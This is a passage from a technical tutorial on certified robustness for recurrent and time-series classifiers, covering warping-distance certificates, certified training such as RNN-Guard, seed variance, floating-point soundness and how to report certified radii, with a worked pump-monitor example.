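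For this they use the Keogh lower bound, which is quick to compute. Around each reading, take the highest and lowest values within the permitted number of steps. These values form an envelope around the sequence. The 2-norm of the amounts by which another sequence leaves the envelope is never larger than the warping distance. Let s_t be the largest distance from reading t to the edge of its envelope, and S the 2-norm of all the s_t. A sequence can differ from the original by up to S without leaving the envelope, so the certificate is zero if r is at most S. For larger r, Liu and colleagues give the radius

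e = √(M² + r² − S²) − M,

where M is the largest s_t.

This formula is too optimistic. Its derivation assumes that the cheapest way to move a distance r from the original is to leave the envelope at one step only, but spreading the excess over many steps is cheaper. With two steps and s_1 = s_2 = 1, a change of 2 at both has norm 2.83 and leaves the envelope by 1.41, whereas the formula gives 1.65. By the triangle inequality, the method supports only

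e = r − S.

For a window of 50 steps with s_t = 0.1 at every step and r = 1.23, the published formula gives 0.91 and the corrected formula gives 0.52.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors with windows of 50 steps, 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and pairs at most 4 steps apart. The table shows some of their results. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and its best value is 1.

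| Data set | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after | Mean radius | Windows with a nonzero radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1 | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99% |
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 11% |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |

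The last detector is almost useless despite having the highest share of certified windows, which is possible because a decision can be stable and wrong. The radii need to be recomputed with the corrected formula, which makes them smaller but does not change which are zero. Also, with 1,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and the stated failure probability of 0.001, r cannot exceed 1.23 and e cannot exceed r, yet the largest reported radii on three data sets are between 2.24 and 2.35. Either the settings differed in those runs or the program contains an error.

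Even with the right formula, the certificate covers only sequences that the 2-norm certificate already covers, because it fits a warping region inside the 2-norm ball. The earlier vibration signal ranges from −1 to 1 and repeats every 20 steps. Over 50 steps, a delay of one step changes it by a 2-norm of 1.56, more than the largest possible r of 1.23. S is also at least 1.56, so the certified warping radius is zero. The method can certify warping only for signals that change little within a few steps, which are the signals warping affects least.

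Liu and colleagues also attacked the COUTA detector with changes of up to 1.0 in warping distance. On UCR-1, the F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with their method. They attribute the advantage to matching the guarantee to the warping distance, but computing a certificate does not change what the detector outputs. The advantage must come from how their detector smooths, probably from taking the median score and removing noise before scoring. The attack's limit of 1.0 also exceeds almost all the certified radii, so these scores measure resistance to one attack rather than the guarantee.

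## Training a model so that an every-step guarantee can be proved

Bound propagation will probably give an ordinarily trained recurrent network an every-step certified accuracy near zero. Tighter bounds sometimes help. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) trained small sentiment classifiers in the ordinary way and tried to certify them against synonym substitutions of up to six words per sentence. For a one-layer transformer, certified accuracy was 0.6% with interval bounds and 38.7% with linear bounds. For an LSTM, it stayed below 1% with every kind of bound tested. The remaining option is certified training, which makes the proof part of the training objective.

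### The training loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which for one training sequence is

log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)),

where m_j is the margin of the correct class over rival j. In certified training, the program also propagates the perturbation set through the network and computes a lower limit ℓ_j on each margin. If ℓ_j replaces m_j, the formula gives a value that the cross-entropy cannot exceed for any sequence in the set. The training loss mixes the two:

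(1 − ω) · log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)) + ω · log(1 + Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j)), with ω between 0 and 1.

Suppose a review has a margin of 4 over the only rival class, and the lower limit on that margin under perturbation is −3. The loss on the unperturbed review is log(1 + e^−4) ≈ 0.02, so ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this review. The loss at the lower limit is log(1 + e^3) ≈ 3.05, and training can reduce it only by raising that limit. The program computes the limits from sums, products and simple functions, so it can differentiate them with respect to the weights.

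Training can increase the certified radius by moving the decision boundary away from the sequence, or by finding weights that are easier to bound. The earlier two-unit linear recurrence has the margin 1 − x_T, but intervals certify a radius of only 1/(2T − 1). A one-unit network with h_t = x_t and the margin 1 − h_T has the same margin as the recurrence on every input, and intervals certify its exact radius of 1. For 100 steps, this change makes the certified radius 199 times as large, although the classifier is no more robust.

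### Tuning, and how training fails

Bounds for the full perturbation set are usually too loose at first to guide training, so most training programs start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* raised both ε and ω over the first 20 epochs (passes through the data) for an LSTM on film reviews, and reached a certified accuracy of 62.5% on 1,000 development reviews. Certified accuracy was only 43.7% when ε was at full size from the start and ω alone rose, probably because the network first learned an ordinary solution that was hard to bound. It was 62.0% when both started at their final values, so raising ε gradually made little difference for this LSTM if ω was fixed. For a convolutional network, which scans the text with small filters, raising ε gradually did help, increasing certified accuracy from 65.3% to 74.5%.

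The toy task of remembering the first word needed a longer initial phase without the certified term. The LSTM trained for 50 epochs in this phase, 50 more while ε and ω increased, and 17 at their final values. Without the first phase, it got stuck in a poor solution.

Besides ω and the schedule, training requires a learning rate and a cap on the size of the gradient. Published caps range from 0.25 to 10. Zhang and colleagues do not state their ω or schedule, so anyone reproducing RNN-Guard has to find both. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective optimisation, which searches for good compromises between competing goals, to tune interval-based training.

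Training must also not be able to change the scale on which ε is measured. If ε limits changes to word vectors that training can adjust, doubling all the vectors halves the relative size of the permitted change. The 2019 work avoids this because its perturbation set is a list of words, so it can train a layer that moves similar words closer together before the program draws a box around them. Without a trained layer before the box, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2%.

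A collapse in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, is a common sign of failure. If a classifier gives every sequence the same label, no perturbation can change its output, so on balanced data with two classes its clean and certified accuracies are both 50%. If both accuracies settle near the share of the most common class, the certified term has probably overwhelmed the ordinary one. A smaller ω, a slower schedule or a smaller final ε may help.

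Bounds can also grow exponentially with sequence length. When intervals pass through the recurrent weights, their widths grow with the absolute values of the entries of W_h. Suppose W_h rotates a two-unit state by 45°. The rotation preserves the length of every vector, but all four entries have magnitude 0.71, so the intervals widen by a factor of 1.41 per step. An uncertainty of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 20 steps. In a tanh network, the intervals then fill nearly the whole range from −1 to 1. Their ends lie where tanh is almost flat, so the gradient gives little information about how to shrink them. Computing the certified loss separately for short and long sequences would reveal this problem.

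A third sign is underfitting. The convolutional network reached 86% clean accuracy on its training reviews, lower than the 89% that ordinary training achieved on unseen reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help.

### RNN-Guard's comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods on three datasets: film reviews (about 39,000 for training and 4,800 for testing), Yelp business reviews (about 560,000 and 38,000) and a balanced sample of toxic and harmless comments. In both training and testing, every entry of every word vector could change by up to ε, which was 0.03 for both kinds of review and 0.05 for comments. Word vectors had 300 entries for the plain networks and 50 for the LSTMs and GRUs.

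FGSM and PGD are adversarial training methods, which train on altered inputs found by an attack. FGSM finds these inputs with one gradient step and PGD with several. POPQORN+ (which Zhang and colleagues adapted from *POPQORN*), Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard are certified training methods. The first two train against changes to one word, while RNN-Guard trains against the every-step set. The table gives every-step certified accuracy in percent, with a dash where training ran out of time or memory.

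| Data | Model, hidden units | Standard | FGSM | PGD | POPQORN+ | Cert-RNN | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Plain, 32 | 0.00 | 3.27 | 49.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 65.29 |
| Film | Plain, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.05 |
| Film | LSTM, 32 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 65.29 |
| Film | LSTM, 64 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.95 | – | 63.85 |
| Film | GRU, 32 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 4.83 | 0.08 | 64.58 |
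| Film | GRU, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.52 | – | 64.97 |
| Comments | Plain, 32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 38.44 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 76.41 |
| Comments | Plain, 64 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 11.17 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 78.48 |
| Yelp | LSTM, 32 | 0.00 | 13.99 | 29.58 | 0.01 | – | 66.39 |
| Yelp | LSTM, 64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | – | 67.68 |
| Yelp | GRU, 32 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 66.93 |
| Yelp | GRU, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 67.65 |

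The loss in clean accuracy varied widely. On film reviews, the LSTM with 32 units lost only 1.3 points with RNN-Guard, while the plain network of the same size fell from 75.00% to 67.58%. This may be partly because the plain network's perturbation set contained six times as many numbers per word. But the plain network lost only 1.2 points on comments, with the same long word vectors and a larger ε, and the LSTM lost 7.4 points on Yelp, so the loss on one dataset is a poor guide to the loss on another.

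The two methods that trained on one-word changes differ from RNN-Guard in both their bounds and their perturbation set, so the table cannot separate the effect of the set from that of the bounds. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, an LSTM trained against one synonym at a time had a certified accuracy of 77.3% for one replacement and 72.0% for six. Its training loss used a final bound for one replacement, but the bounds on the hidden states allowed every word to change, which may explain why the guarantee extended to more words.

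### How much of the gain is robustness?

RNN-Guard trained its models with the same kind of bound later used to evaluate them, which favours it in the table. Accuracy under attack helps to show whether low certified accuracy comes from a loose bound or a fragile model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) raises the same problem for attention. The next table gives results for the 32-unit LSTM on film reviews.

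| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD attack | Certified | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.24% | 44.70% | 0.41% | 9.4 |
| FGSM | 75.89% | 62.23% | 1.00% | 23.2 |
| PGD | 75.95% | 62.14% | 0.65% | 152.7 |
| POPQORN+ | 74.77% | 38.91% | 0.97% | 460.8 |
| Cert-RNN | 74.61% | 36.19% | 0.69% | 14,392.9 |
| RNN-Guard | 73.94% | 67.61% | 65.29% | 3,486.6 |

The standard LSTM is correct and stable on at most 44.70% of reviews, and RNN-Guard's LSTM on at least 65.29%. If the certificates are sound, certified training raised the share of robust reviews by at least 20.59 percentage points. Certified accuracy rose by 64.9 points, but some of that gain may come from weights that are easier to bound rather than from greater robustness.

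RNN-Guard's guaranteed gain over adversarial training is only about 3 points here, and it disappears elsewhere. On Yelp, the PGD-trained LSTM with 32 units kept 71.43% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 68.53% for RNN-Guard, and its clean accuracy was 4 points higher. The PGD-trained network may be the more robust of the two, although the proof covers only 29.58% of its reviews. Zhang and colleagues call RNN-Guard the best choice for defending against changes to several steps, but their results support this only when a proof is needed.

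They also used a stronger, adaptive attack, and its results contradict the certificates. Accuracy under this attack was 56.80% for RNN-Guard's LSTM on film reviews, below its certified accuracy of 65.29%. For the plain network with 32 units on comments, accuracy was 36.56% under attack, while certified accuracy was 76.41%. This is impossible if the certificates are sound and both tests used the same ε and the same inputs, as the description suggests. The PGD-trained plain network shows the same conflict (29.54% under attack, 49.82% certified), so certified training is not the cause. Either the attack made changes larger than ε, the inputs differed, or the certification program contains an error. RNN-Guard's certified figures are provisional until someone finds out which of these happened.

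The evidence for a real gain is stronger in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, where every word could change to one of up to eight similar words. An ordinary LSTM kept only 6.9% accuracy under attack on long film reviews, so the model itself was fragile. Certified training with intervals gave a certified accuracy of 63.0%, a gain of at least 56 points. Training on randomly altered reviews raised accuracy under attack to 33.0% but left certified accuracy at zero.

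### Training time

On one graphics card, training the LSTM on film reviews with RNN-Guard took about 370 times as long per epoch as standard training. On Yelp, one epoch took nearly 13 hours, so 20 epochs would take more than 10 days. For the plain network on film reviews, an epoch took 40.7 seconds with RNN-Guard, compared with 3.7 seconds for standard training and slightly more than 40.7 seconds for PGD training. The products in the LSTM probably cause the large difference between architectures.

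Intervals require much less computation. In the 2019 work, an epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Tighter bounds may add little once the network has adapted to intervals. In the synonym experiments from 2020, certified accuracy for six replacements was 76.2% with intervals and 76.6% when linear bounds were also used in training and testing. The difference is smaller than the variation between training seeds. For the transformer, the figures were 76.6% and 77.4%. Because the interval bounds did not take into account the limit on the number of replacements, the interval figures also hold when every word may change. It therefore makes sense to try intervals first and use tighter bounds for the final certificate.

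### Contraction or noise instead

If a network's weights enforce contraction, training needs no propagated bounds and certification takes one run of the model. This approach also works for any ε, whereas certified training targets a chosen one. But the constraint does not by itself produce large margins, and Brau and colleagues point out that training still has to push the decision boundary away from the inputs. The constraint also shortens the network's memory. If designers impose it on each layer separately, it restricts the layers more than necessary, as Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) explain in *LipSSM*. Their state-space model passes information between consecutive layers to obtain a tighter overall bound.

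A penalty in the training loss can encourage contraction instead of enforcing it. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 recurrent networks with an objective that enforced stability, then computed Lipschitz bounds. Their bound exceeded the largest sensitivity they could find by less than 1% for one step and by about 30% for long sequences. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) extends stability conditions for LSTMs to estimate and adjust how long a network takes to recover from a disturbance.

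Training for randomized smoothing takes little more computation than ordinary training, because it only adds noise to each example. However, each certified prediction may require running the model 1,000 times or more. Certified training, as in RNN-Guard, makes epochs slower but adds nothing to prediction time. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger smoothing radius by maximising a differentiable substitute for it. It divides the radius for an agent's whole run into a local radius for each step.

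### Work since 2025

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 train recurrent, attention or time-series models with every-step bounds in the loss. Recent papers on sequence models mostly improve the proof, as Ataei does, or build a sensitivity limit into the architecture, as Yoshino and colleagues do. Certified training in general remains active, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as the core of all recent leading methods.

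The closest example with real time series is *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023). Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues trained models whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation, and tested them on forecasts of medical measurements and on images. Their method reduces the computation so that it grows in proportion to T² log² T, where T is the integration time, instead of exponentially in T. The recurrent networks in the comparisons above all classified text, so an engineer who trains a pump classifier this way has to measure the loss of clean accuracy on the pump's own data.

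## Checking a radius and reporting what it does and does not promise

A reviewer has to check what a certified radius covers and whether it is correct. Suppose the maker of a pump classifier reports only "a certified radius of 0.05". The radius could apply to one reading or to all of them, be measured in sensor units or standard deviations, and describe one favourable window or the average over a test set.

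### Restate the claim

It helps to rewrite the claim as one sentence before looking at the method. For the pump, that sentence might be: "For 84% of the test windows of exactly 100 readings, the label is correct and provably stays the same even if all readings change at once, each by at most 0.02 units." The table lists what the sentence and its supporting notes must contain.

| Item | What to state | Likely misreading if it is missing |
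|---|---|---|
| Steps | One step, at most k, or all | A single-step radius passes for an every-step radius |
| Norm | Norm within a step, and the rule across steps | A whole-sequence radius passes for an every-step radius |
| Units | Physical units, with any scaling | 0.05 standard deviations passes for 0.05 units |
| Length | The number of steps in the proof | The radius gets quoted for longer inputs |
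| Property | Same label, or output within a stated band | A stable forecast passes for an exact one |
| Confidence | Deterministic, or the failure probability per input | A statistical bound passes for a certainty |
| Model | Weights, preprocessing, number format, any noise and vote | The deployed program differs from the certified one |
| Test set | Number of inputs and how they were chosen | A result on easy inputs passes for a general one |

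Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, propose a similar list for smoothed audio classifiers, covering the vector that receives the noise, the type of noise, any processing after it, and the scale of the reported radius. If the published material doesn't specify an item, the reviewer can look for it in the code. Readers can't use a radius without knowing both its norm and its unit.

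### Attack the same set

The attack has to search exactly the set in the restated claim. For an every-step set under the ∞-norm, a standard choice is projected gradient descent. With m for the margin, it starts from random changes within the limit and repeats

δ_{t,i} ← clip(δ_{t,i} − η · sign(∂m/∂x_{t,i}), −ε, ε)

for every step t and feature i. Here η is a small step size, and clip moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. Under a 2-norm limit, the attack follows the gradient itself and shrinks any δ_t longer than ε back to length ε. Padded steps stay fixed. Several random starts and a separate run for each rival class make the attack stronger. For sensor data it is worth starting some runs from a constant offset or a drift.

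If the attack appears to change an input's label within its certified radius, there is an error. The altered sequence may lie outside the set, the attack may have used a different version of the model, or the proof may be wrong. Recomputing every ‖δ_t‖ in the original units and running the altered sequence through the deployed program distinguishes these cases. Ladner and colleagues apply a strict version of this check in the 2026 verification competition. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input. The organisers then test, with no tolerance, whether the input satisfies the specification, and compute the output themselves with fixed software.

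For a smoothed classifier, the attack has to target the vote, not the underlying network, and each certificate may be wrong with probability up to α. With 1,000 certified windows and α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates is up to one, so a single failure does not prove a mistake in the method, though twenty would.

An attack can expose unnoticed errors in a certifier's code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies inputs from a Lipschitz constant. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. With ReLU units these changes cancel, so the classifier was no more robust than before. The program still computed tiny Lipschitz constants and reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test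 images were correct and robust to changes with a 2-norm of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A second bug made the program certify, at every ε, any input whose class scores were all equal, even though such an input has zero margin.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a test suite of 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while staying robust nearly everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss the failures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark of this kind in which every instance has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

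The networks in the competition's benchmark are feedforward, so one can test a verifier for recurrent networks on small models whose exact radii are known. The linear recurrence with two hidden units from the discussion of interval bounds has a radius of 1 at every length, and its two-step tanh version has a radius of about 1.10. A verifier that certifies a radius of 1.2 for either model is unsound.

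At a fixed ε, every test window belongs to one of four groups: wrong before any change, broken by the attack, correct and certified, or correct with neither a proof nor a successful attack. A report should give the size of the last group, because these windows remain undecided. In *POPQORN*, average attacks were at least 13 times as large as the certified radii, so the range of ε in which robustness is unknown is very wide.

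### Show the whole curve

Suppose two pump classifiers label all test windows correctly. Classifier A has a certified every-step radius of 0.025 units on every window. Classifier B has a radius of 0.085 units on 20% of the windows and 0.01 units on the rest. Both have a mean radius of 0.025 units.

| ε in sensor units | Certified accuracy, A | Certified accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
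| 0.02 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 20% |

For a sensor with an error limit of 0.02, model A is certified on every window and model B on a fifth of them. For a sensor with a limit of 0.03, only B has any certified windows. The two models still have the same mean radius, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε (counting misclassified windows as radius 0). A window with radius r raises the curve from 0 to r, so a few very large radii can make up for many small ones.

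The share of inputs certified can fall steeply as the allowed perturbation grows. Ryou and colleagues certified 75% of single-word voice commands at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB, so a table with only the first figure would give readers a poor idea of the second.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with the mean radius for smoothed classifiers. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises very fast as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Training can therefore improve the mean by increasing p on inputs that were already safe.

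Their example uses σ = 1, α = 0.001 and two equally common classes. One classifier outputs the same class for every input. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of each input.

| Noisy copies per input | Mean radius, constant output | Mean radius, 90% on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier has the larger mean radius with 50 copies, the smaller with 100 and the larger again with 200. At a small ε, its certified accuracy is 50%, while the other classifier's is close to 100%. Sun and colleagues found ten papers that adapted the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these based the claim on the mean radius alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set.

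The median radius can also fail to distinguish between models. For σ = 0.0025, Park and colleagues report a median of 0.007996 for both spoken keywords and environmental sounds. This is 3.20σ, the largest radius any classifier can get from 10,000 votes, reached only when all the votes agree. At least half of the recordings in each set reached this maximum, so the two medians reflect the number of samples and can't be used to compare the models.

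Sequence models also need a separate curve for each range of lengths. If a test set contains 300 short windows with 95% certified accuracy and 100 long ones with 35%, the overall figure is 80%, which describes neither group. The number of windows also limits precision. With 100 windows, an estimate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points.

### Count again

Suppose a smoothed pump classifier receives 1,000 test windows. It labels 900 correctly and 60 wrongly, and abstains on 40 because the vote is too close. It certifies 630 of the correct labels and 20 of the wrong ones at the required ε.

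| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Certified and correct, out of all windows | 63.0% |
| Certified with any label, out of all windows | 65.0% |
| Certified and correct, leaving out abstentions | 65.6% |
| Certified and correct, out of correctly labelled windows | 70.0% |

Only the first is the certified accuracy. The last is a reasonable measure of the verifier, and Lin and colleagues report it, skipping misclassified inputs and counting a proof that takes longer than 120 seconds as a failure. Multiplying it by the model's accuracy on the same inputs, including the skipped ones, gives the certified accuracy.

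The share of inputs certified, whether or not they are labeled correctly, can exceed the classifier's accuracy. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports on a classifier of particle-physics measurements that labels 71.91% of its test set correctly. In real arithmetic, 82.88% of the test set is certified, but only 62.69% is both certified and correctly labeled, so the classifier is provably stable but wrong on about 20% of the test set.

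Abstentions can matter more than anything above. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, classifiers abstained on up to 68% of inputs when noise also covered features that an attacker cannot change. Leaving these inputs out of the denominator could make such a classifier look almost perfect. Someone also has to decide what the pump does when the classifier returns no label.

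### Variation between training seeds

Networks trained from different random starting weights reach nearly the same accuracy, but their certified accuracy can differ a lot. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped training each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They tried to certify the first 100 test images for each network under the ∞-norm, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars.

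| Images | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.057 points for digits and 0.198 for Mars. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest reported improvement was 9.85 points.

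The digit result looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. The mean share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to shifting the curve by roughly 0.001, or 14% of ε. Moderate differences in radius produce large differences in certified accuracy where the curve is steep. Plotting one curve per seed would show this directly.

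For Mars, most of the standard deviations are about 5 or 6 points. Chance differences on individual images could produce that much variation in a sample of 100 even if all ten networks were equally robust on average. This would explain why networks that did well on the first 50 images often did not do well on the other 50. The correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31 for Mars, but at least 0.97 for digits.

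Le and Cao measured the spread on image networks trained without certified training, so it may not apply to recurrent networks or to the many surveyed papers that used certified training. The spread does not affect a certificate for one finished network, because the proof concerns that network's actual weights. It does matter for claims that one training method is better than another, and for anyone who retrains the model, because the old certificates then no longer apply. Choosing the best of several seeds is legitimate if the final certified accuracy is measured on windows that were not used to choose the seed.

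### Real arithmetic and floating point

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format (float32), adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Calculated from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Rounding can thus make a network produce outputs that its proof rules out, and the outputs can depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers.

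*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to refute certificates from two verifiers. Murray showed that global Lipschitz bounds, though conservative, do not always prevent this. He found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, an attack restricted to valid images found no false certificates.

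Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit of the digit classifier's last hidden layer and gave the output layer a constant that cancels this in exact arithmetic. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A certifier whose code had been formally verified still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a 2-norm radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found another image within that distance that the float32 network classified differently. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and they remain after the constant cancels the large values. After similar changes to two other classifiers, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates.

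Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order or precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These attacks require someone to tamper with the weights, so they are mainly a concern for models from an untrusted source.

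Murray addresses this by requiring a larger margin, with a proven allowance for rounding. This reduced the share of digits that were certified and correct from 95.40% to 95.17%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, but using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 27.52%. The theory requires activation functions that cause no rounding, so it does not cover standard LSTMs, which use tanh and the sigmoid.

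In a recurrent network, rounding acts like a small disturbance at every step, so the geometric series from the contraction method also bounds the accumulated rounding error. If rounding moves the hidden state by at most 10⁻⁶ per step, the total after 100 steps is at most 10⁻⁵ for a contraction factor of 0.9 and 0.0026 for a factor of 1.05. A reviewer should therefore ask which number format and hardware were used, and how far the proven margin exceeds the difference between a 32-bit and a 64-bit run. That comparison is only a measurement, but it would reveal a model like the altered digit classifier.

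### Preprocessing outside the proof

A proof that starts after preprocessing applies only to the processed features, so the reviewer needs a further bound to extend it to the sensor input. Park and colleagues compared adding noise to a waveform with adding it to the waveform's log energies in a set of frequency bands. On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, 65.53% of recordings were correct with a nonzero radius when the noise was added to the waveform, and 68.42% when it was added to the features. These figures are not directly comparable, because σ is measured in sound pressure for the waveform and in log energy for the features.

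Processing the input after adding noise causes a different mismatch. When Park and colleagues limited noisy keyword recordings to values between −1 and 1, the share fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The processed waveform differed from the clean one by about 272 times the norm of the noise. Their figures imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square value of 1, so the limit would cut off much of even a clean recording. The certificates are still valid for changes to the waveform, but they apply to a classifier that includes the limiter and don't cover a deployed system without one.

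### A radius quoted for another length

Park and colleagues' results also contain an example of the length problem. The median radius is 0.007996 for both sets, but the keyword clips last one second and the environmental clips five. The certified change is 84 dB below the signal for keywords and 91 dB below it for environmental sounds. They attribute this difference to waveform energy. At equal loudness, the longer clips have five times the energy because they have five times as many samples, which accounts for the 7 dB. If the change is spread evenly over all samples, the same whole-sequence radius allows each sample of the longer clip to change by only 1/√5, or 45%, as much.

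An every-step radius proved for one sequence length does not carry over to other lengths either. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) sets a maximum length for each verification query. Its program solved one query for 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an earlier tool had produced no result after 24 hours. A certificate from such a method should state the maximum length, which is 180 steps in this case. Quoting a 100-step radius for 1,000 steps requires running the proof again at 1,000.

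### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A wrong label can be certified too, so an input that an attacker has already altered enough to change its label can still receive a certificate. A certificate therefore cannot show whether an attack has taken place. An attacker can also use a kind of change the certificate does not cover, such as rotating an image or shifting a signal in time, or use published certificates to avoid searching where no adversarial example exists. They worry most that users will see the word "guaranteed" and drop other protections.

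They accept the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also concede that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified norm and radius.

Sensor tolerances meet that condition, so a certificate gives reliable information here, contrary to their claim that only its absence does. Suppose the pump monitor certifies each window as it arrives, with ε = 0.02. Every true value lies within 0.02 of the received reading, so the true window is in the perturbation set and would get the same label. The engineer can therefore rule out measurement error as the cause of the label without knowing which readings were wrong. The label may still be wrong for other reasons.

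This reasoning holds only while the sensor meets its specification. For security, an engineer has to combine certification with something that enforces the limit, such as authenticated readings.

### A sample report

The following report concerns an invented pump classifier. The sensor's maker specifies an error of at most 0.02 units per reading, and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 units.

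| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | All 100 readings at once, each by at most ε |
| Length | Exactly 100 readings, no padding |
| Property | The label, "healthy" or "worn", stays the same |
| Method | Linear bound propagation, deterministic, 60 seconds per window; timeouts count as uncertified |
| Preprocessing | Fixed standardisation, included in the proof |
| Arithmetic | Proof in real numbers, deployment in float32; the proof requires a margin of 0.001, and the largest measured rounding difference is 0.000004 |
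| Test set | 500 windows from pumps not used in training: 400 healthy, 100 worn |
| Seeds | Certified accuracy at 0.02 units between 76.2% and 87.4% over five trainings; deployed network chosen on other data |

| ε, standardised | ε, sensor units | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 84.0% | 91.6% |
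| 0.1 | 0.04 | 41.2% | 86.0% |

At a radius of 0.02 units, 420 windows are correct and certified, 38 are correct but undecided, the attack breaks 12, and the model misclassifies 30 even without a perturbation. Nine of those 30 are certified for the wrong label. The attack never succeeded within a certified radius. Certified accuracy is 88% for healthy pumps but 68% for worn ones, which an operator would want to know before relying on the overall figure.

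The results justify the conclusion that, on 84.0% of the test windows, the label is correct and would have been the same with error-free readings. According to the specification, the true readings are within 0.02 units of the recorded ones, and the certificates cover that distance.

Two sensors of the same type may each be off by 0.02 units in opposite directions, so their readings can differ by 0.04. At that distance, the certificates cover only 41.2% of the test windows, so they do not justify the claim that a second sensor would have produced the same correct label on 84.0% of them.
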